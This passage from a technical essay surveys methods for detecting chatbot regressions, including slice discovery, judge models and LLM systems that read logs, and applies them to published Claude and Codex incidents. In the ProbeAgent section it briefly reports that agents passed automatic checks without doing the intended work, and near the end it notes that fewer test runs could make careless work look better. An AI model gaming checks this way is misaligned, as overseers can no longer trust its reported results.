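The exponents set how much each part counts. If the comment falls in a slice where the classifier did badly on the labelled data, Edisa marks it as a likely error. The researchers tested this with three classifiers on nine datasets. On average, 51% to 63% of the examples Edisa marked were real errors, depending on the classifier. The figures were 47% to 51% when they took the same number of examples on which the classifier was least confident, and 38% to 51% for Domino.

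With toxic and non-toxic as the only labels, the sum has two terms. For a chatbot, $y$ would have to range over every correct reply to a request, and nobody can list every good reply to a request for a cover letter, for example. An operator could reduce the labels to "good" and "bad" and use a judge's estimated probabilities as $\hat{y}$. The sum would again have two terms, but the result would depend on the judge.

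Hua and colleagues also recommend at least twice as many labelled examples as unlabelled ones, which is impractical for chatbot traffic. Edisa can detect only the error patterns in its labelled data, which won't include those from a regression that begins after the data was labelled.

Weak supervision avoids human labels altogether by combining several unreliable sources, such as keyword rules and existing models, into one estimated label, called a pseudo-label. An operator could combine a judge's score, a complaint detector and a language check. To weight the sources, it has to estimate how accurate each one is, and their agreement with one another provides a way. Put accuracy and agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three sources err independently and are equally accurate on good and bad replies, the first source's accuracy is

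$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

where $m_{12}$ is the agreement between sources 1 and 2. If the three pairs agree on 65%, 62% and 60% of replies, the values of $m$ are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. This makes $a_1$ equal to 0.6, which means that the first source is right 80% of the time.

Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, gave Domino pseudo-labels in place of true ones. They used the two slices it found to adjust the weak supervision sources, then trained a new classifier. On a mushroom dataset, one version of the method raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.866 to 0.935, close to the 0.982 it reached with true labels, but another version reduced it to 0.790. The experiment measured the final classifier, so it doesn't show whether a person would recognise Domino's slices as groups.

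The same paper explains why pseudo-labels can fail on unfamiliar groups. It assumes that each source of labels is most accurate on one kind of example and less accurate on examples further from it. For instance, a bank's rule based on credit scores may work for most applicants but not for recent immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. Shin and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a source's accuracy on a group falls towards random guessing as the group's distance from that kind of example increases. One of their sources was right at least 90% of the time for one group and 60% to 70% for another.

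With random guessing, $t$ equals $f$ and the group's failures disappear, as in the last row of the first table. The groups nobody thought of are probably also least like the examples people used to develop the rules. The agreement formula can't detect when sources miss the same errors. For example, if neither the judge nor the user notices missing rows, they agree that the reply was good, and both look more accurate.

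### Spending a small number of human labels

People can grade replies on any standard, including ones that no program can check, but they can grade only a small share of the replies. If an operator grades 1,000 random replies after the update that breaks 1% of traffic, about ten will come from the broken group. About five of those will be bad, along with about 50 replies from the rest of the traffic. Five cases are too few for most algorithms to find the group, but someone who reads all 55 bad replies might still notice it, much as the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains.

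Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Chatterji and colleagues had people check a sample of 149 conversations, and Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on their paper, notes that the graders barely agreed about the quality of the interaction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.13 for quality and 0.46 for the topic of the conversation. People should agree more on narrow questions, such as whether a table has all its rows, but someone has to know which question to ask.

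People can use the labels to measure the judge's errors in each group, but this can take more labels than comparing the groups without the judge. They would have to grade about 200 good replies in each group to tell a false-flag rate of 10% from one of 20%, but only about 130 replies in each group to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 10%.

It makes more sense to use the substitute signal to pick the ten most suspicious groups and have people grade 130 replies from each, 1,300 in total. The grading would show that the group with the high false-flag rate is actually healthy. It would still miss any slice that the signal ranked below the top ten.

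The judge can then make those labels go slightly further. Fiedler recommends caution with any correction but got the steadiest results from an estimator called PPI++, which uses human labels from the model under test:

$$\hat{r} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{graded}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the failure rate people found in their sample, and the other two terms are the shares the judge flagged in the whole group and in that sample. Suppose people found 10% of 200 replies bad, and the judge flagged 18% of those 200 but only 16% of the whole group. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the estimate falls to 9.2%. For a judge with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, this adjustment makes 200 human labels about as informative as 260 would be without it. The human labels correct for the judge's bias in the group, so a biased judge makes the estimate less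 precise but not systematically too high or too low.

People can also help define a slice. In the toxic-comment experiment from *Active Slice Discovery*, an algorithm chose which comments an annotator should check, and the most effective strategies picked those the algorithm was least certain about. For a slice of comments that readers disagreed with, Zhang and colleagues' neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available slice labels, but it needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the slice's share of the comments, because a classifier that always answers "no" also scores well when the slice is small.

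The slices in that experiment came from categories people had defined beforehand, and every comment was already labeled as toxic or not. A chatbot operator would have to find the first few bad replies and suspect a common cause before an annotator could confirm which other replies belong with them.

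## Language models that read logs and propose failure patterns

A language model can read some records, guess at common causes of failure by writing down patterns such as "the user pasted a long table", and then check many more records against each description. Nobody has to prepare a column for pasted tables, and the affected conversations don't have to lie close together in an embedding space.

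Let $h(x)$ be 1 if record $x$ fits a written hypothesis $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. The system compares how often the hypothesis holds in two collections, $A$ and $B$:

$$\Delta(h) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose $A$ contains bad replies and $B$ good ones. If 12% of the bad replies and 1% of the good ones answer a user who pasted a long table, the difference is 11 percentage points, and long tables are worth investigating. Most published systems use answer keys to split their records this way, but open-ended traffic has none. An operator without grades can instead compare replies from before and after an update, but a large difference shows only that something changed.

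### Hypotheses from a sample, counts from the whole log

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The system analyses traces, which are step-by-step records of what AI agents did during a task, including the tools they used and the results.

A coordinating model sends out "scouts" and "investigators", which are also language models. Each scout typically samples 50 to 200 traces and proposes hypotheses. Each investigator tests one hypothesis on all the traces or a large part of them. It has a cheaper model answer a question about each trace, saves the answers as a new column, and compares that column between successful and failed attempts. SliceLine would have needed this kind of column in advance. The final report includes only hypotheses that an investigator confirmed.

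The scouts' instructions also cover omissions, which a text search can't match directly. A scout works out what text the trace would contain if the agent had taken the expected step, searches for it, and compares the traces that have it with those that don't. To find missing table rows, for example, it could search for replies that contain the table's last row and then examine the replies that don't.

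One finding came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of 112 failed attempts that used Python, the code ran without errors but modelled the problem wrongly. Counting error messages would not have revealed this pattern.

Manglik and colleagues gave reports to professional engineers and asked them to improve the software around an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent originally completed 27.0% of the test tasks. Six engineers who read Insights Generator's report raised this to 57.4% on average, while six who read a simpler system's report raised it to 43.2%. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the result may partly reflect one unusually good or bad report. On longer professional tasks, the success rate rose only from 19.4% to 20.5%.

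The researchers also tried statistical methods, including subgroup search and clustering, on 40 to 60 hand-made attributes of each trace. A judge model preferred Insights Generator's report in all 48 comparisons. This suggests that reading the traces reveals more than searching a fixed set of attributes, but the judge rated only how useful the reports seemed and did not assess whether their findings were true.

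All the traces came from graded benchmarks. Without grades, the task becomes what Manglik and colleagues call "unsupervised pattern discovery". Scouts can still look for poor work that produced no error message, but they must then judge the work themselves, and the investigators have no independent record of success to compare with.

### Grouping failures by what went wrong

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates new test questions instead of reading existing logs. The system starts from benchmark questions that a model got wrong and writes more questions, some on new topics and some that slightly vary an earlier question. It uses web search and Python to establish the correct answers.

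When the model fails, GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference answer and describes the error. ProbeLLM joins this description to the question before computing the embedding:

$$z(x) = \text{emb}\bigl(x \,\Vert\, \text{error}(x)\bigr)$$

A language model that reads logs and proposes failure patterns can group failures across different topics, as a Clio facet about what went wrong can. For example, it can group a sales table and a wedding plan that are both missing their last rows.

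ProbeLLM then looks for dense groups of failures and has a language model describe each group. The describing model sees a few failures from the centre of the group and a few from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If a chatbot cuts off a 60-row table but copies a similar 20-row table in full, the pair suggests that length matters. In the studies of image slices, people who saw only failures could not make this comparison.

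ProbeLLM found 19 groups of failures in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with an average of 13 failures each. Clustering the model's failures on existing benchmarks gave only four groups, with an average of 60 failures each. Between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found in five models belonged to no group. People who checked the generated questions judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. ProbeLLM needs reference answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended requests to future work.

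*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents. A program checks whether each task succeeded, and a reference solution shows that the task is possible. For each failure, a language model records the mistake, when it happened, the condition that triggered it and how to correct it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved the report, a sibling task might involve querying a database and saving the result.

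Across 22 combinations of models and agent software, ProbeAgent collected 1,244 failures and wrote 536 descriptions. The descriptions were much more specific than ordinary categories. In a subset of 961 failures, ProbeAgent spread the 264 in the category "incomplete" over 163 groups. Two annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions they checked and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups.

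The 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, or about 2.2 per group, so many descriptions cover only one or two incidents. A language model can explain a single failure convincingly without having found a pattern. The sibling tasks gave a better test of whether an error was systematic. The system tried 94 explanations on at least three siblings each. The error recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings for only 20 explanations, and never recurred for 48.

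ProbeAgent rejected 987 candidates in 1,451 rounds of building tasks, often because an agent could pass the automatic checks without doing the intended work.

### Error types missing from the training data

*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) presents SEEED, a system trained on conversations with error labels and designed to recognise types of error that were absent from its training data.

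A language model first summarises the conversation, focusing on signs of an error in the last reply. Two smaller networks convert the conversation and the summary into numbers. Training moves examples of the same error type closer together and different types further apart, in the hope that new types will also form separate groups. When a group matches no known type, a language model writes a definition for it. One dataset had a type called "Ignore", for replies that fail to address the question. With that type left out of training, the language model produced the definition "Off-Topic Response".

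Petrak and colleagues hid between a quarter and three-quarters of the error types during training. The table shows how often the systems then correctly classified errors of the hidden types.

| Dataset | SEEED | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error, generated dialogues | 22–34% | 11–17% | 10–12% |
| Soda-Eval, generated dialogues | 30–39% | 0–31% | 9–10% |
| ABCEval, people talking to chatbots | 50–68% | 25–49% | 6–11% |

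GPT-4o did poorly even though its prompt defined every type, including the hidden ones. It is an old model, and current models would probably do better.

These tests assumed that every conversation ended in an error and that the total number of error types was known, so SEEED never had to distinguish bad replies from good ones. If 95% of a chatbot's replies were good, SEEED would sort those into error types too.

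### Verdicts on a deployed model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an operator's situation. It describes a system from the AI company Fastino Labs that repairs small models already in use. Each record in the system's log contains the input, the model's output, a pass or fail verdict, a corrected output and the reason for the verdict. Either a judge model or a person can give the verdict.

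Pioneer Agent groups the failures and decides which ones training could fix. It then tests each suspected weakness by writing new inputs and sending them to the deployed model. If long inputs seem to cause failures, it lengthens inputs that the model handled correctly until the model fails. A chatbot operator could run the same test with a table, adding rows until the reply omits some.

After this check, the system builds training examples, retrains the model, and rejects the new version if it gets too many previously correct answers wrong. On a task that sorts requests into 30 categories, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. However, Atreja and colleagues built the logs from public benchmarks, not from real users, and a label chosen from 30 options is much easier to grade than open-ended writing such as a cover letter.

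In a review of 90 studies of agent logs, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, conclude that claims based on logs need suitable evidence, something to judge against, and validation. The five systems get their knowledge of failure from different places:

| System | What identifies a failure | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| SEEED | Error labels in the training data | Dialogues with no known types to learn from |
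| ProbeLLM | Reference answers | New questions and ungraded answers |
| Insights Generator | Benchmark grades | Common behaviours, good or bad |
| ProbeAgent | Programs that check the result | Records of what agents did |
| Pioneer Agent | Verdicts from a judge or a person | Unsorted inputs and outputs |

Of these sources, only a judge's verdicts are readily available for open-ended traffic, so an operator using any of these designs there would depend on the judge's accuracy. The spreadsheet and exam results show how well language models find patterns after someone has separated failures from successes.

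### Comparing replies before and after an update

Some methods don't require judging which responses failed, because they only describe how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) had GPT-3 read a few texts from each collection and propose differences, and another model then checked those proposals on a larger sample.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) introduced a version called D5, in which the analyst also states a goal. GPT-3 proposes 60 hypotheses, and a second model estimates how well each hypothesis fits each text. D5 keeps a hypothesis if a t-test gives a p-value of at most 0.001. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of 60 meaningless hypotheses would pass by chance.

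*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to comparing two language models. One model reads replies from both and describes how they differ. Another model then receives the description and a new, unlabeled reply, and scores from 0 to 100 how likely the reply is to come from a particular one of the two. If the description is useful, the scores separate the two sets of replies. A statistical correction limits the expected share of findings that are false.

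The instructions in that method emphasize differences in content more than differences in style or formatting. An operator worried that replies have become three times as long would have to change those instructions.

In 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced HypotheSAEs, which generates hypotheses using a sparse autoencoder. This type of network represents a text by a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating and testing many such hypotheses together. An operator could compare how often each feature is active before and after an update and have a language model describe the features whose frequency changed most.

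The features can vary between runs, though, so a second autoencoder might lead to different hypotheses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

These descriptions, like the rate of disagreement between two versions, show that behavior changed but not whether the change is a failure. For example, "The new replies more often ask what the user means" could describe a more careful chatbot or a more annoying one.

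As with an overall failure rate, a shift in the mix of requests can look like a change in the model. Let $s_g$ be the share of requests of type $g$, and $m_g$ the share of replies to them that show some pattern. With primes for the period after the update, the pattern's overall frequency $q$ changes by

$$q' - q = \sum_g s'_g\,(m'_g - m_g) + \sum_g (s'_g - s_g)\,m_g$$

The first sum measures changes in how the model replies to each type of request, and the second measures changes in the mix of requests. Kireyev found a rise in refusals for a fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo, and most of that rise came from changes in the mix of requests. A comparison of the raw logs would still show more frequent refusals in the later replies.

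An operator can avoid mistaking a change in requests for a change in the model by sending the same requests to the old and new versions. If the old version is no longer available, comparing replies within each type of request removes the effect of changes in how common each type is. But if the requests within a type become riskier, the remaining difference will still look like a change in the model.

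### What a sample of 200 records can miss

A language model can't propose a pattern that never appears in the records it reads. If a share $p$ of all records shows the pattern, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one example is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a pattern occurs in 0.1% of records, the chance that a sample of 200 contains at least one example is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. One example may not be enough to reveal the pattern, because an ordinary failure rate of 5% would put about ten other bad replies in the same sample. The table also shows the chance of getting three examples, which would make a shared cause easier to notice.

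| Share of records with the pattern | At least one in 200 | At least three in 200 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 32% | About 630 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.1% | About 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 2% | About 1 in 760,000 | About 63,000 |

Using several scouts helps less than it might seem. If eight scouts each read 200 random records, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them sees an example of the 0.1% pattern, but a less than 1% chance that any one scout sees three. So the coordinating model would have to notice that different scouts had reported similar oddities.

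Manglik and colleagues' experiments barely tested this limit. Their three main collections held 236 to 296 traces, so one scout with a sample of 200 could read most of any of them. An investigator that counted the whole collection would also be testing a hypothesis largely on the traces that had suggested it.

Once a model has proposed the right failure pattern, counting its occurrences is easier, but false matches remain a problem for rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in 0.1% of records and the model counting it wrongly accepts 1% of the others, false matches outnumber real examples by about ten to one.

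Comparisons between two periods also need large samples. If an update introduces a fault in 0.1% of replies, D5's filter would need about 11,000 replies from each period to have a 50% chance of accepting a correct description of the fault, even if the second model made no mistakes.

### Choosing which records to read

An operator can improve these odds by reading suspicious records first. The flag from earlier sections catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly marks 5% of good ones. If a fault spoils 0.1% of replies and another 5% are bad for other reasons, the fault accounts for about 0.77% of flagged replies. Drawing a sample of 200 from flagged replies instead of all replies raises the chance of at least one example from 18% to 79%, and of at least three from 0.1% to 20%.

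That works only if the flag can detect the fault. If a judge doesn't detect missing rows and flags those replies as rarely as good ones, they make up 0.065% of the flagged sample. The chance of seeing an example then falls to 12%, which is lower than in a random sample. Keeping part of the sample random therefore makes sense.

The 2022 forerunner of D5 used another kind of targeting, giving GPT-3 texts that were especially representative of the difference between the two collections. ProbeLLM decides where to search next with a rule that an operator could adapt to choose topics in a log. For a topic $v$, the score is

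$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}}$$

where $\hat p(v)$ is the failure rate seen so far, $N(v)$ is the number of records read on that topic, and $N$ is the number read in total. The weight $\beta$ controls how much the search favours topics it has hardly explored. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 records read, a topic with ten failures in 50 records scores 0.50. A topic with no failures in five records scores 0.96, so the search reads more of that one first. This stops the search from spending all its time on a known problem. It still needs a way to recognise each failure, and it can't help much when a fault is spread thinly over every topic.

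A sparse autoencoder can avoid sampling at this stage because it can process every record before a language model names any features. But it may not have learned a feature for a rare fault.

### Mistakes that the reader shares

Reading more records doesn't help if the model reading them makes the same mistake as the chatbot. If both place Montreal north of London, for example, the model could read a thousand replies containing that error and never propose it as a failure pattern.

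The finding about faulty Python solutions shows how this can happen. In 19 attempts, the agent cross-checked its work but never detected that it had modelled the problem wrongly, because it checked the calculation against the same mistaken assumptions.

Using a model from a different company to read the logs may help, but only where its mistakes differ from those of the model being analysed. Manglik and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse traces from OpenAI models. They also had GPT-5.4 repeat the judging of the reports, and its rankings largely agreed with Claude's. This agreement makes it less likely that Claude's rankings only reflected a bias toward one style of report. It doesn't show whether the two models would find the same failures or miss the same ones.

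Tools give more independent evidence, because a program can look up the latitudes of London and Montreal, or count the rows in a table, without relying on a language model's answer. However, the model reading the logs has to run the check, and it may not do so when an answer already looks right.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot avoids part of this problem. If the old version answered "London" and the new one answers "Montreal", the model reading the logs can report that answers about latitude have changed without determining which is correct. A person can then check the answers against a map.

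## How the methods would have fared on two known series of regressions

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of six faults that made its Claude models worse for some users, three in 2025 and three in 2026. The three faults in 2025 overlapped, as did the first two in 2026, and the company took weeks to trace each series. Nobody seems to have tested slice discovery methods on the logs from either period, so any judgment of how the methods would have done must rest on the published accounts.

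### Server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own service. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the problems began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

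About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) that rarely belonged in the reply. People who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

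At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the TPUs. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

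Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the bad conversations, and the complaints described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

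### Claude Code faults in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the later faults to changes in the software around the model. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on April 7.

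On March 26, Anthropic made a change intended to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

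The company began investigating complaints in early March, but says they were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

The work people brought to Claude Code was changing too. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 sessions that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. If the more valuable tasks were also harder, failures could have become more common even with no fault in the system.

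### Searching the serving records

OpenAI ran something close to an attribute search on this kind of data. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. The team trained models to relate hourly user retention to the language model, client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. Retention is a crude error signal, but it can be measured without grading replies.

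Separate evaluations on each type of hardware found slight problems with some older machines. The retention analysis partly supported this, and OpenAI removed the machines. The team found no single large fault behind the complaints, so this is modest evidence that the approach works, but it does show that a large operator can link these attributes to what users do.

Such a search would have been well suited to Anthropic's routing error, which sent some short requests to servers meant for long ones. A routing system has to choose a server for each request, so data on where each request went should have been available. Anthropic has not published how often the misrouted replies were bad. If 10% of them were, compared with 5% of other replies, the overall failure rate for Sonnet 4 would have risen by 0.04 percentage points at first and by 0.8 points in the worst hour.

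An operator comparing the two groups directly would need about 430 correctly graded replies from each. If the grader were a judge model that catches 70% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, the operator would need about 2,200 from each. Collecting that many is easy once the table has a column for server type. But SliceLine would have discarded the smaller group in early August, because 0.8% of the data is below its default minimum size.

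The sales channel was another clue, because misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. One Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had never noticed a problem. Counting complaints per thousand users on each channel might have pointed to Anthropic's own service before anyone suspected the routing.

Overlapping faults would have complicated the results. In late August, a Sonnet 4 request could hit the routing error, the corrupted output and possibly the compiler bug, so a search might have returned "Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service" as one bad slice with several causes. Comparing models would have helped to separate the causes, since Opus 4.1 had the corrupted output without the routing error, and Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler bug.

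### Stray characters and missing tokens

A simple check would have been enough to detect the corrupted output. It would flag any reply containing a script that appears nowhere in the user's messages, with an exception for translation. If the fault put stray characters into one reply in 1,000, and the check wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000, it would flag about 1,100 of a million replies from the faulty servers and about 100 of a million from healthy ones. The hardware column would then show where the flags came from. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

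Codex had a similar symptom with a different cause. It sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. In Tibo's example, an English explanation ends in Korean. The team traced this to a bug in how the system restricts which tokens the model may choose, and estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A character check would detect the faults at both companies but wouldn't identify their causes.

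The compiler bug would have been harder to find because it left less obvious traces. It depended partly on batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which changes with what other users are doing. Conversation logs are less likely to record batch size than the model or the hardware. The model and hardware might still have been enough to narrow the search to Haiku 3.5 on TPUs, if the error signal was sensitive.

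The model's own probabilities could provide one. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that two systems running the same model can give the same token different probabilities. The paper aims to remove such differences from training, but an operator could also look for them in live traffic by recomputing the probabilities for a sample of replies with a slower, exact method.

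Let $p_t$ be the recomputed probability of the most likely token at step $t$, and let $k$ be the number of steps at which the live system chose that token. If the system picks tokens according to their probabilities, $k$ should be close to the sum of the $p_t$. The shortfall, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t p_t - k}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

Over 1,000 steps with $p_t = 0.9$, the most likely token should appear about 900 times. If the bug removed it from consideration at 5% of the steps, it would appear about 855 times, which gives a $z$ of 4.7. Nobody would have to read or judge the replies, but the operator would have to keep the exact tokens and pay to process them again. Anthropic doesn't report having tried this.

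A test before release might have taken even less work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". Comparing the approximate method with the exact one on many inputs could have revealed the compiler bug without any user data. The test might still have missed the bug, because it appeared only when certain operations ran before and after.

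### Session history and settings

The caching bug affected sessions that had a break of more than an hour at any earlier point. Somebody would have to compute this from the timestamps and add it as a column. A column for the time since the last message would not be enough, because the fault continued long after the user came back.

Cache misses were a good error signal that required no judgement of quality. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that Claude doesn't have to process it again on the next turn. One miss is normal after a long break, but the bug caused misses on later turns as well, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. If a user sent 20 more requests after a break, a healthy session might have one miss and a faulty one as many as 20. SliceLine could use the number of misses as its error score and would probably return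 "longest break over an hour" near the top of its list. That result would also connect the complaints about forgetfulness with those about usage limits, which had seemed to be a separate problem.

Unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The failing group therefore consisted of sessions with both a long break and certain experimental settings, so the search would have needed columns for those settings too. The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes, and 60 flags form 1,770 pairs.

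The lower reasoning effort poses a different problem because it affected most users. Suppose 90% of sessions ran at medium effort and failed 10% of the time, while the rest failed 5% of the time. Medium effort would be 5 points worse than the other sessions but only 0.5 points worse than the overall average. DivExplorer compares groups with that average, so it would rank medium effort low. Slice Finder compares each group with the remaining data, so it would measure the full 5-point gap.

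Even the full gap could mislead, because people who switch back to high effort may have harder tasks, which would make high effort look worse than it is. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence. If it assigns the new version to users at random, the version column will separate two groups with similar tasks, which removes this problem.

Opus 4.7 had no such comparison group for the brevity instruction, because Anthropic released both on the same day. Only the older models had traffic from before the change. The 3% drop was also small. If it meant solving 67% of tasks instead of 70%, an operator would need about 3,800 correctly graded tasks both with and without the instruction to detect it. With the imperfect judge from the routing example, the operator would need nearly 10,000 of each.

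Coding logs do contain some ready-made grades, because Claude Code often runs a project's tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) searched session transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a pass, which reveals bugs that Claude fixed before saving its work. A model then separated out the cases where the test itself was wrong or where someone had planted a bug to check the tests. The number of such bugs could serve as an error signal for both the effort setting and the brevity instruction. However, a model that runs fewer tests will record fewer failures, so careless work could look like an improvement.

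### A language model reading its own sessions

InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who blamed instructions to be "short and concise" for making Claude skip re-reading its source material. Skipped reading can be seen in the logs, and one customer had already measured it. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public report calling Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. Claw Times, citing The Register, says the report covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times Claude read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.

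Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report by analysing its own session logs, according to a passage quoted in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint. This is the closest thing to a field test of the log-reading methods from the previous section. The analysis used no graded replies and found a large change in behaviour while Anthropic was still investigating.

The report was less successful at finding the cause. Its title attributed the problem to February updates, but the earliest change in Anthropic's account dates from March 4. The report also found that violations of an automatic check for behaviour such as stopping too early rose from zero before March 8 to about ten a day. A jump from exactly zero could mean either that Claude changed or that the check was new. Laurenzo's sessions came from a consistent kind of work, so a shift in the mix of requests was less likely to explain the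 result than it would be for an operator.

Anthropic ran one retrospective test, on code rather than logs. It gave its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### The methods compared

The table assumes that each method has the best error signal available for the fault. "Embedding clustering" refers to a method such as Domino, adapted to use a failure flag, and "topic clustering" refers to a Clio map coloured by the same flag.

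| Fault | Attribute search | Embedding clustering | Topic clustering | Model-read logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Yes, by server type | No | No | Only with server records |
| Corrupted output | Yes, by hardware and model | Unlikely | No | Symptom, if sampled |
| Compiler bug | Partly, by hardware and model | No | No | Perhaps odd wording |
| Lower reasoning effort | Yes, if some users keep the old setting | Perhaps, among hard tasks | Perhaps, among hard tasks | Less careful work, but not the cause |
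| Caching bug | Yes, if breaks are a column | No | No | Forgetfulness, and perhaps the link to breaks |
| Brevity instruction | Yes, by prompt version, with thousands of grades | Perhaps, among hard tasks | Perhaps, among hard tasks | Shorter replies, but perhaps not the harm |

Clustering does badly because requests that share a server type or follow an hour's break don't share a topic, so they are spread across many clusters. The two changes that made Claude think or write less are partial exceptions, because they probably did more harm on difficult work. Quality might therefore have declined more in a cluster of complex programming tasks than in a cluster of simple questions.

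Embedding the replies instead of the requests would help little with the corrupted output, because one Thai word barely changes the embedding of a long English answer. Clustering descriptions of what went wrong would work better, because many of them would mention unexpected characters. An engineer would still need the hardware column to find the affected servers.

Attribute search has the best results in the table partly because Anthropic has already published the causes of the regressions, so someone looking back knows to include a column for long breaks. In March 2026, the longest break in a session would have been a much less obvious choice than the server, the model or the client version.

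### When the fault has a subject

The ranking reverses if a fault is confined to one subject. Suppose an update makes a chatbot get half of its answers about doses of veterinary medicine wrong. These questions make up 0.1% of traffic, and all other replies fail 5% of the time. Because the questions are spread evenly across servers, client versions and subscription plans, the failure rate rises from 5% to 5.045% in all of them, and an attribute search on serving records finds no group that fails more often than the rest.

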